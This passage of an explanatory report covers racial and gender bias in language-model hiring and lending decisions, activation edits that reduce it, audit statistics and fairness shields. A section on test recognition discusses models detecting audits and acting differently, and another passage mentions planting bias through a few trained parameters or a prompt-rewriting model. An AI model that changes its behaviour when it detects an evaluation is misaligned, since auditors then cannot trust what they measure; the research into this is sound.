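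*Biases in the Blind Spot* found the same problem in lending. When the researchers added a sentence about religion to loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, showed as many unmentioned biases on the loan task as a related model without that training.

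Models do sometimes mention group membership, however. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its responses to unaltered applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Whether a response mentions race is therefore only weak evidence of whether race affected the decision.

### Editing the model's activations

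Karvonen and Marks instead weakened the information about race and gender inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in that space, so moving the point along that direction changes how strongly the model represents the concept.

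The edit has four steps, which the researchers carried out at every layer, once for race and once for gender:

1. They ran the model on short invented scenarios that differed in the person's group, and averaged the activations for each group. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation σ, so that coordinates with naturally large swings would not dominate: d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε). The constant ε, 0.0001, prevents division by zero. They then rescaled d to length 1, which gives the direction u = d / ‖d‖.
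3. They measured how far each average lies along u and took the midpoint: b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u). The dot product r·u multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.
4. While the model screened real résumés, they moved every activation v to that midpoint along u: v′ = v − (v·u − b) u. With two directions, they subtracted the race term and the gender term together.

As a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose the group averages are (7, 5) and (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (6, 4), which becomes (3, 4) after dividing by the standard deviations and (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. The averages lie at 8.2 and 1.4 along this direction, so the midpoint is 4.8.

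Suppose a résumé with one name produces the activation (5, 6), and the same résumé with another name produces (2.6, 2.8). These lie at 7.8 and 3.8 along the direction u. The edit moves the first back by 3.0 and the second forward by 1.0, so both end at (3.2, 3.6). The rest of the model then receives the same numbers for both candidates. The edit doesn't change anything the model represents at right angles to u, which hopefully includes most of the qualifications.

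Real activations will rarely line up so neatly. Even in this example, the scaling turned the direction slightly away from the line between the two averages, so they are still 2.4 apart after the edit, down from 7.2. The edit reduces the information about a group but may not remove all of it, so the operator has to measure the remaining gap in decisions.

The choice of a midpoint also matters. In early trials, the researchers set the position along the direction to zero instead. That worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral, but the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers.

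### The remaining gap and the cost

With the edit applied, the gaps in the four downloadable models were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. This held for the college test and for a demanding prompt that combined General Motors' text with the top-10% rule. Without the edit, gaps on that prompt had reached 7.6 points. The directions came from invented scenarios, many of them unrelated to hiring, but they also worked on real résumés, which is good evidence that the edit isn't just fitted to one prompt.

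Karvonen and Marks measured the cost with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and also recorded how the average interview rate changed:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before, realistic prompt | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
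| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of knowledge was small except in Gemma 3 12B. In simple prompts, interview rates moved by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in realistic prompts mostly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma 3 12B's rise of 13.5 points. Raising the interview rate of white candidates to that of Black candidates increases the average by half the racial gap, and the same holds for gender, so two gaps of 12 points would add at most 12 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well as less biased, and an employer would have to reset its threshold.

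MMLU also does not measure whether an edited model still prefers the stronger of two candidates, which is what an employer most needs to know. The prompts had no detailed job descriptions, and the edit covered only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female). Disability would need its own direction. Wang and colleagues found that later training pushed the deeper layers of Olmo 3 toward lower hiring odds for disabled candidates but higher odds for women and Black candidates.

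### Does an edit carry over to another prompt?

An earlier study, Nguyen and Tan's *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), had less encouraging results. It tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented applications for university places and jobs. Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones.

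Instructions did badly here too. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion more than doubled its bias in hiring, and several stronger wordings made it reject everybody. To measure bias on a scale from 0 to 50, Nguyen and Tan calculated the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no answers that each profile received under Asian, Black, Latino and white names, then averaged it over all profiles. A model that rejects everybody scores 0, the best possible score, so they also tracked acceptance rates.

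For their edit, the researchers looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together represent race. They used a training procedure to search for directions along which replacing one applicant's position with another's should change the decision just as swapping the names would. In Gemma, the most useful subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. They then replaced each applicant's position in it with the average over all races.

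| Where the edit came from and where Nguyen and Tan used it (Gemma 2B) | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, same prompt | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Hiring, same prompt | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2.3 |
| From admissions to hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| From admissions prose to a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| From names to stated race | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

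The edit carried over from admissions to hiring, but it failed when the same admissions facts appeared in a bulleted list. The bias score fell in that test only because the model's admission rate dropped from about 41% to about 4%. When the prompt stated race outright, averaging the model's entire representation at that layer worked about as well, so targeting the race subspace added little. Results for Llama were weaker still.

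Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and deliberately took their directions from one kind of text and tested them on another. Their models were several times larger than Nguyen and Tan's. They also edited every layer and every piece of text, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last position in the prompt. Either difference could explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred and Nguyen and Tan's often did not, but neither study tested them separately.

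Cook and Kazinnik's loan study falls between these two. They built control vectors, which also represent race as a direction, from pairs of sentences such as "A Black man was rejected for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man. Across five models, adding a multiple of the vector to the activations cut racial differences in interest rates by 33% on average and by about 70% at most. With a full application that stated race, the average difference fell from 32.4 to 9.5 basis points in Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 6.5 to 6.1 in the 8B version. In one test on Mistral that used colleges to signal race, the average difference shrank, but the number of applicant pairs with different rates rose from 58 to 72 out of 197.

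These figures are probably close to a best case, because Cook and Kazinnik tried a range of strengths for each model and prompt and reported the one that left the smallest difference on their simulated applications. They also edited only one group's applications at a time. For Mistral, the best setting edited white applicants' applications under a short prompt and Black applicants' applications under the full one. A lender using the method this way would have to know each applicant's race and process the groups differently, which fair-lending rules are meant to prevent. Karvonen and Marks's edit avoids that problem because it applies the same formula to every applicant.

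### Who can use an edit

Editing activations requires access to the model's weights and control over the computer that runs it. An employer who uses GPT-4o or Claude through the vendor's service has neither. Karvonen and Marks had the same limits, so they could measure the gaps in commercial models but not repair them. The vendor could apply an edit, but its customers could check the result only by comparing decisions. Cook and Kazinnik expect banks to run downloadable models on their own machines to protect customer data, and those banks could edit activations themselves.

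The same access also allows closer auditing. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes tests that shift a model's activations along a gender or race direction and record how its scores change, in credit scoring and other tasks. Auditors can use these alongside name-swap tests to check whether the scores depend on race or gender.

Tripathy and Buckmann show why such a check is useful even when decisions look fair. In their mortgage models, pushing the activations in one racial direction reversed nearly all decisions in some settings, while pushing them in the opposite direction had little effect. The sensitive direction in Gemma 3 was the reverse of the one in Qwen 2.5, so an operator can't assume an edit tuned on one model will suit another.

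Access to the weights also makes it easier to do harm. Tripathy and Buckmann made a fair model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 added parameters in a single layer. An operator who relies on an edit therefore needs ordinary security controls over who can change the model's files, and a way to confirm that the edit is still running. File controls would not prevent every attack. A second language model caused significant bias against applicants with Black-sounding names just by rewriting the prompt, without ever asking for a biased decision.

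## Bias audits that reach different verdicts on similar models

An operator who adds an instruction to a prompt or edits a model's activations needs an audit to tell whether the change worked. But audits of similar models have reached opposite verdicts, partly because they use different question formats. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models the same kinds of requests for financial help in several formats. The models slightly favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, and slightly disfavoured some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it.

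### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to length and content. Each appeal appeared under names that signalled every combination of four racial groups and two genders, for a total of 600 requests. The models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked sets of requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among the requests in a set.

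In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind white claimants, equivalent to dropping one place in every 15 sets. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, but the margin of error includes zero, and Black claimants showed no measurable difference. Only Asian claimants, therefore, clearly did better than white claimants in the ratings but worse in the rankings.

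For the sets, Lukk used two kinds of presentation. A transparent set contains the same appeal several times under different names, so the comparison is obvious. A disguised set gives each name a different story. The stories and positions rotate across sets, as in this design for four stories, A to D:

| Version of the set | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, A | Black, B | Hispanic, C | Asian, D |
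| 2 | Black, C | White, D | Asian, A | Hispanic, B |
| 3 | Hispanic, D | Asian, C | White, B | Black, A |
| 4 | Asian, B | Hispanic, A | Black, D | White, C |

Every group appears once with each story and once in each position, so a better story or an earlier position helps all groups equally on average. Any remaining difference comes from the names or from chance.

The disguise changed how the models divided money. In transparent race sets, the typical model always gave everyone the same amount, but in disguised sets it did so only 2% of the time. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap from $25 to $102. The cause of a claimant's trouble mattered much more than race or gender. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more on average than those whose own choice had caused it.

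Some of the increase to $121 may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance gaps in opposite directions raise the average instead of cancelling out. Chance gaps arise when a model weighs four different stories, but not when it splits the money equally.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a related mistake in an early draft of their work. They compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeat runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial bias. But the range of six random draws is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of that ratio was due to chance.

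### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles for each domain from AgentFairBench and combined them with the 40 names Lukk had used. They sent 40,726 requests to five models from different companies: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked them in sets of four.

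The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men). At the usual 5% level, 36 tests produce about two false alarms even if no bias exists. The researchers therefore applied a correction that raises the level of evidence required for each test, and none of the 36 differences was statistically significant after it.

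Black applicants' ratings were still 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half the advantage Lukk had found. Either difference would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. Morla and colleagues tested other models on the same profiles and also found small differences in hiring scores. Wherever a difference remained significant after their correction, profiles with names that signalled white men scored lowest.

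The yes-or-no results show how two audits can disagree about one model and both be right. Gao and colleagues found in their much larger name-swap test that Qwen3.5-397B gave callbacks to Black-sounding names 1.04 percentage points more often. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test gave the same model 120 applications with Black names and 120 with white names. A gap of 1.04 points would change about one decision in 120, too few for this test to detect.

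Lukk's ranking instructions also required a strict order and treated ties as invalid answers, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that forcing an order may explain part of the original reversal. When they sent Lukk's own aid requests to their five models, both effects went in the same direction as in Lukk's published results, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

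### How firm each null result is

A finding of no difference is useful only if the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this first by adding biases of known size, called planted disparities, to see whether their analysis recovered them. In the triage rankings, the analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with margins of error that included zero. The method therefore works for large biases but is unreliable for biases about the size of the disputed ranking penalty.

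They also used an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap as large as a chosen margin. For rankings, the margin was Lukk's 0.067 positions. The test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval,

estimated gap ± 1.645 × standard error,

lies between −0.067 and +0.067.

The first 150 sets of hiring applications gave too wide an interval, so the researchers added 600 more. Across all 750, the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.008 positions (standard error 0.027), with an interval of about −0.036 to +0.052, which is inside the margin. The researchers decided to add the extra sets after seeing the first result, and they report those sets separately from the 36 planned comparisons. The hiring ratings narrowly passed a similar test, with a bound of 0.084 points against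 a margin of 0.090.

| Rankings | Standard error | Margin of error at 90% | Smallest gap the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, 750 sets | 0.027 | 0.044 | 0.074 |
| Lending, 150 sets | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.132 |
| Triage, 150 sets | 0.083 | 0.137 | 0.232 |

In lending and triage, the margin of error is larger than 0.067, so even a measured gap of zero would have failed the equivalence test. A penalty of the size Lukk reported could therefore exist in either area undetected. To match the precision of the hiring result, the researchers would need roughly three times as many lending sets and nine times as many triage sets.

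The last column assumes 80% power and a single test at the 5% level. With correction for 36 tests, a gap may need to be up to about 44% larger to be detected.

The hiring equivalence test compared Black and white applicants, but Lukk's 0.067 penalty was for Asian claimants, and Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The test therefore rules out a penalty of that size for Black applicants in hiring but doesn't directly test the one Lukk reported.

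*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) provides a medical example of the same unevenness. In its larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. But the smaller study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended opioids. Reporting both results only as "no bias detected" would make them look equally strong.

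### The order of the candidates

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 in standardised units, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The data show that the position effect exists, but not that it is larger than the demographic effect. Roy and colleagues found the opposite preference in their four models. When they listed four résumés, the strongest was most likely to win when it was listed last, and less likely the closer it was to the top.

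Order becomes an audit problem when groups are unevenly distributed across positions. Suppose Black applicants are listed first in 40% of sets and white applicants in 10%. An advantage of 0.11 positions for being listed first would then create an apparent racial gap of 0.033 positions, half the size of the penalty Lukk found. Rotating the order removes this error from the audit's averages, but it doesn't help an applicant whose application lands in an unfavourable place in a deployed system.

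The applications can also differ in quality between racial groups, as Vohra and Ravikiran found in their own data. After they reworded the rating instruction, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants. But the test schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those assigned white names. When the researchers compared scores for the same applications under both wordings, the racial difference in the effect of the new wording was only 0.01 points.

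### Redacted résumés and forced choices

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) examined whether a model can still infer an applicant's background from a redacted résumé, and whether it then treats the applicant differently. Chen and Xiao made 31 versions of each of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The versions had no names and listed the same language, English. They differed only in a closing section about interests and community activities, which could signal an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background with strong, moderate or faint cues.

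On average, the models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. All of them were right every time when the cues were strong, but their success ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the cues were faint. An employer who tests redaction only with strong cues would therefore miss large differences between models.

Chen and Xiao tested whether the section affected decisions by pairing each résumé with a copy that lacked it. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal. When the instructions forbade ties, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. They also tended to choose résumés with the extra section, and did so more often when the section had no ethnic cues (64.8%) than when it signalled any of the five backgrounds (58.8–63.4%).

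When models had to choose between minority and Anglo versions of résumés, the minority versions had a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. The disparity disappeared once ties were allowed. When the models scored résumés separately, any ethnic effect shared across the models was below 0.13 points out of 100. A forced choice can favor the same group every time, even when the difference is that small.

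An employer with one interview slot, however, has to choose between equal candidates. If it leaves that choice to the model, the order of the files or a trivial preference may decide who gets the interview. The 0.39 ratio does not validly measure how the models rate the candidates, but a workflow that forces choices could produce a real disparity of the same kind.

Forced choices also cannot explain every gap between groups when résumés are redacted. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested anonymised résumés with subtle cultural markers. Résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian applicants ranked highest, and those with markers associated with Indian and Malay applicants ranked lowest, both when models compared résumés directly and when they scored each one individually. The average ranks do not show how large the differences in score were.

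### When a model recognises a test

Lukk suggests that models split money equally in transparent sets because they detect an audit or have learned to respond carefully to prompts that resemble one. Another explanation is that equal treatment is correct when two requests differ only in a name. Vohra and Ravikiran added two control conditions that help separate these explanations. In each, all the names came from a single group. The four applications were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood in the first condition, and differed in quality in the second, a placebo.

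They then showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. One version of the question listed five possible purposes, including a fairness test, and the other was open-ended.

| Set of four applications | Called a fairness test, with options | Called a fairness test, in own words | All four tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical except for race | 100% | 89% | 100% |
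| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different applications, race varies (disguised) | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Different applications, race constant (placebo) | 74% | 5% | 0% |

The 70% figure for disguised sets is misleading, because models chose "fairness test" just as often for the placebo, which contained no comparison between groups. Offering the answer evidently prompted them to give it. How often models mentioned a test in their own words suggests that the disguise worked, though a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

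The second row weakens the idea that models tie candidates only to hide a racial preference, because they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. In Lukk's control, the requests differed in the cause of the claimant's trouble, and the typical model split the money equally in only 3% of those sets. But a cause can be relevant to who deserves help, while a hobby is not, so Vohra and Ravikiran's control is closer to the racial comparison. The hobby control doesn't settle the matter, because the models also labelled those sets as fairness tests, so identical content and a recognisable test always occurred together.

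Recognising a test also differs from acting on that recognition. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better within each company's range. The questions that worked best for one model could work poorly for another, so a low score may reflect the question more than the model's ability.

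Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared several measures of detection, behaviour and internal representation in open models. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant. Some apparent detection of tests was a response to layout. For example, Gemma 2 9B's detection accuracy fell to chance when real requests could also be formatted like benchmark questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the same concern about methods that look for test awareness in a model's activations.

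Wording that resembles a test can change what a model does. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, had six older open models choose pronouns for people described by physical traits. The models used "they" more and "he" less when prompts mentioned gender or looked like test questions. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered their average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%, so the change can't be attributed simply to the models believing they were being tested.

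When a model recognises a transparent audit and ranks every candidate equally, the result doesn't show that the model is hiding a bias. It also doesn't show how the model would rank applicants who differ in experience, which employers need to know.

### Building a sound audit

An audit should cover every format in which the workflow uses the model's judgment. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five mostly older models estimated salaries from 2,484 résumés with male and female versions. Average salary estimates were 0.98–2.82% higher for the male version in every combination of model and recruiter role. In Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, nearly all models from 2024 or later favoured women. An audit of interview decisions could therefore miss a gap in pay. Part of the salary gap came from adjectives Keita and colleagues added, such as "decisive"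 for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions had the same adjectives, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

For rankings, the test sets should mix applications of different quality and rotate names, applications and positions, as in Lukk's design. Placebo sets with the same structure show how large a gap can arise by chance. The auditor should also confirm that each group received equally strong applications, including in any subset analysed separately. Historical hiring data often don't meet this condition. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Fairness* that a common fix for biased training data seemed to achieve equal treatment by the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they evaluated it with data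 from a controlled experiment on age discrimination.

Planted disparities should include the smallest gap that would matter to the operator, and the audit should apply the same decision rule to them as to the real results. *CleanScore* (2026) audits benchmark scores for an unfair advantage on published questions. In its simulated audits with a planted ten-point advantage on mathematics questions, the basic statistical test detected the advantage 96% of the time, while the stricter rule that the researchers had committed to beforehand detected it 5% of the time. A planted disparity of this kind checks the statistics, but it can't show whether the model behaved differently because the items were recognisable as a test, so the audit also needs disguised items.

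The report should state the detection limit for each format and domain, in units the operator can interpret. If an employer considers a two-point gap in interview rates unacceptable, an audit that can't detect gaps smaller than five points can't rule one out. This also applies to audits required by law, such as those New York City requires for some hiring tools.

The auditor should test the exact prompt, model version and settings in use. Karvonen and Marks found that adding company descriptions to the prompt brought back gaps that anti-bias instructions had seemed to remove. Vohra and Ravikiran used only minimal prompts, mostly with reasoning switched off. When they switched it on for two models, Black applicants' advantage in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. In Young and Matthews's tests, the share of responses that gave the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged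 from 6% to 93% across models and settings. They recommend testing each deployed configuration and measuring how often its answers change when the prompt stays the same.

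## Run-time filters that enforce a fairness limit

A run-time filter sits between the model and the applicant and can change a decision before it takes effect, whereas an audit measures the system's decisions from outside. Security engineers widely use such filters, including firewalls, which can block a single forbidden connection. Unfair treatment is harder to block one case at a time, because a single rejection rarely shows whether the applicant's group affected it. A filter that counts past decisions can still keep the gap between two groups' selection rates below a limit, but only by treating some applicants differently because of their group.

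### What one run can show

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes monitors that only watch a system's steps as it executes and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some identifiable bad thing never happens. Whether a single execution, or run, breaks such a rule can't depend on other runs, and any violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

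"No program may send a message after reading a file" and "Only a recruiter may issue a rejection" are both safety properties. For the first, the monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file.

Observing a single run of a program is not enough to determine whether it leaks a secret. If the program prints the number 7, whether this reveals anything about the secret depends on what it would have printed if the secret had been different, and the monitor never observes that run. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, which may also block harmless runs.

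### Comparing two runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a rule about the whole set of runs a system can produce. "The name made no difference" is a hyperproperty because it compares the actual run with a hypothetical one in which the same résumé had a different name.

Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, treat group membership as if it were a secret that must not leak into the decision. If P(g, u) is the decision for a person in group g with other characteristics u, the rule is

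P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) for every pair of groups and every u.

Security researchers call this noninterference. Existing software can prove it from the source code of a short loan program, but language models are far too large for such proofs. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods for verifying neural networks usually fail above about 1,000 neurons.

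Two runs are enough to disprove noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider show that an analyst can check a rule of this kind by running a system alongside a copy of itself and treating the pair as one system. A name-swap test applies the same idea by experiment. An employer could run this test live by sending each résumé to the model again under another name and holding back the decision if the answers differ. Such a filter can do more than Schneider's monitors because it creates the second run itself. But it doubles the number of model calls and checks only the signal the employer swaps, and some answers will differ by chance.

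Gupta and colleagues' monitor compares real cases instead. It stores every decision and raises an alarm when a new input closely resembles an earlier one but gets a different result, then lists the earlier cases for a person to review. In their tests, which included a model with more than 350 million parameters, each check took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds.

If the filter raises an alarm, the model treats some similar people differently, provided the operator has defined "similar" sensibly. A lack of alarms is much weaker evidence that the model treats similar people alike, because the two people whose cases would expose the problem may never both apply. Even if they do, the first may have been refused long before the second applies and triggers the alarm.

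### Selection rates belong to a whole stream

Equal selection rates are a different kind of rule, and Clarkson and Schneider's closest example is a limit on a system's average response time over all runs. No single slow run permanently violates that limit, because enough fast runs can bring the average back down. Likewise, later acceptances can make up for any one rejection.

A filter can enforce a limit on the gap between groups' selection rates only if the whole stream of applications counts as one run, so that it can calculate the rates from the run's history. If each application is a separate run, the filter never has enough information. The rule also needs a deadline, such as "the gap is at most 0.20 after 20 applications", because nobody can ever detect a violation of "the rates will eventually be equal".

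A program can accept two groups at equal rates even when group membership affects every decision. In an example from Teuber and Beckert, applicants belong to group 1 or 2 and have characteristic 1 or 2, with all combinations equally common. A program that accepts people whose two numbers match accepts half of each group, but changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision. Acceptance rates can also differ when a system doesn't use group membership. Bhutta and colleagues found that mortgage systems that excluded race still approved Black applicants less often.

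The simplest use of a count is monitoring. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) show in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a monitor can track the selection rate so far by updating one stored number after each decision. It can't determine the long-run rate without some assumption about how the system behaves, because the rate could change at any time, for example when a vendor updates the model. A monitor that estimates a model's underlying rate with a 5% chance of error at each check will also almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs long enough. An operator who wants to act on any alarm therefore needs wider margins of error that hold across all checks at once.

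### How a fairness shield works

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, propose a filter that overrides decisions. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of overriding it. It doesn't receive the résumé. The operator chooses a number of applicants T, called the horizon, and a limit κ. After T applicants, the tally must satisfy

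|a₁/a − b₁/b| ≤ κ,

where a and b are the numbers of applicants from groups A and B, and a₁ and b₁ are the numbers accepted. This must hold in every run, whereas most earlier methods promise fairness only on average. Among all the ways of meeting the limit, the shield uses the one with the lowest expected total cost of overrides.

An override could carry a larger penalty when the model is confident, which would steer overrides towards borderline cases. The experiments used the same penalty for every override.

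The method finds the cheapest overrides by working backwards from the last applicant:

1. It assigns a cost of 0 to every final tally within the limit and an infinite cost to every other.
2. It goes back one applicant. For each possible tally and each possible next applicant, it compares following the recommendation with overriding it, and keeps the cheaper option.
3. It averages those cheapest costs over the possible next applicants, weighted by how likely each is. The result is the expected cost of the tally.
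4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the first applicant.

In symbols, the expected cost v of a tally is

v(tally) = Σ θ(x) × min{v(tally after following), c + v(tally after overriding)},

where x is a possible next applicant with a recommendation, θ(x) is its probability and c is the cost of the override. Only the four counts matter, and the order of past decisions doesn't, which keeps the calculation small. A shield for 100 applicants took about a second to compute. If the operator's estimates of θ are wrong, the limit still holds, but the overrides may cost more than necessary.

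### The last of 20 applicants

Suppose an employer expects 20 applicants, ten from each group, and limits the gap in acceptance rates to 0.20. After 19 decisions, it has accepted six of ten applicants from group A and three of nine from group B. The last applicant is from group B, and the model recommends rejection. Rejecting the applicant would leave group B at three out of ten and the gap at 0.30, which is over the limit. Accepting the applicant would bring group B to four out of ten and the gap to exactly 0.20, so the shield must accept, however weak the application is.

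The calculation also shows why the override can come so late. One applicant earlier, group B stood at three out of eight with two people left. Suppose the model rejects 70% of group B applicants, including applicant 19, and each override carries a penalty of 1. Overriding immediately incurs the full penalty, while waiting incurs 0.7 on average, because there is a 30% chance that the model will accept applicant 20 without an override. The shield therefore lets the rejection of applicant 19 stand, and applicant 20 benefits from arriving last. If the model had been unsure about applicant 19 and the penalty for that override had been only 0.4, the shield would have overridden the rejection immediately.

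This example works only because the employer knows the group sizes in advance. If applicant 20 turned out to be from group A, that group would end at seven or six out of 11, depending on the decision, and the gap would be about 0.30 or 0.21, both over the limit. A shield that has to allow for this possibility must intervene earlier to keep the gap within the limit.

In an extreme case, the first 19 applicants are all from group A and the last is from group B. Group B's selection rate will then be either 0% or 100%, so to be sure of meeting the limit, the shield would have to accept at most three of the 19 or at least 16 of them, whatever their qualifications. Cano and colleagues expect such sequences to be rare in most uses.

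The shield also corrects gaps that arise by chance. A model that accepted each person with a probability of one half, regardless of group, would exceed the 0.20 limit in about 26% of such batches. In those batches, the shield would override some of the model's decisions even though the model has no bias.

### Reported results

Cano and colleagues tested shields on conventional classifiers, some of them trained to be fair, using public datasets about income, reoffending, German credit and bank marketing. The gap in selection rates exceeded the limit in 44% of cases without a shield and in none with one. At a limit of 0.10, the average loss of accuracy was at most about 9%, and it was usually smaller for models trained to be fair.

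The shields can also enforce equal opportunity, which compares selection rates only among people who turn out to be qualified. Unshielded models broke this limit in 65% of cases, and shielded models again never did. But accuracy losses reached about 60%, and exceeded 50% on the German credit data, which would make a classifier useless. This version also requires each person's true outcome after the decision. Lenders don't learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, so they couldn't use it on real applications.

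Most employers and lenders keep taking applications after the horizon. Restarting the same shield for each batch doesn't guarantee a fair total, as an example built from Cano and colleagues' formulas shows:

| Applicants | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 0.09 |
| Next 100 | 89 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0.09 |
| All 200 | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.80 |

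The gap in selection rates is within the 0.10 limit in each batch, but the overall gap far exceeds it because most of group B applied when the system accepted almost nobody. In simulations with ten batches of 50, restarted shields kept the overall gap within the limit in 96% of runs. Dynamic shields, recomputed for each batch from the full tally, did so in every run.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a newer design that overrides decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the gap grows. This avoids sudden switches between doing nothing and forcing a decision. In one version for a single rate, the probability of an override is four times the squared distance from the target, so it is 4% at a distance of 0.1 and 36% at 0.3. The shield overrides only decisions that would increase the distance. It keeps the rate within a wide range with high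 probability and moves it towards a narrower target over time. The long-run guarantee is weaker if the model's own behaviour keeps changing.

The researchers compared the designs on three of the same datasets, with a limit of 0.15 and, for the energy shield, a long-run target of 0.075:

| Shield | Average gap after 500 people | Average number of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.026 | 24.7 |
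| Restarted for each batch | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 5.9 |

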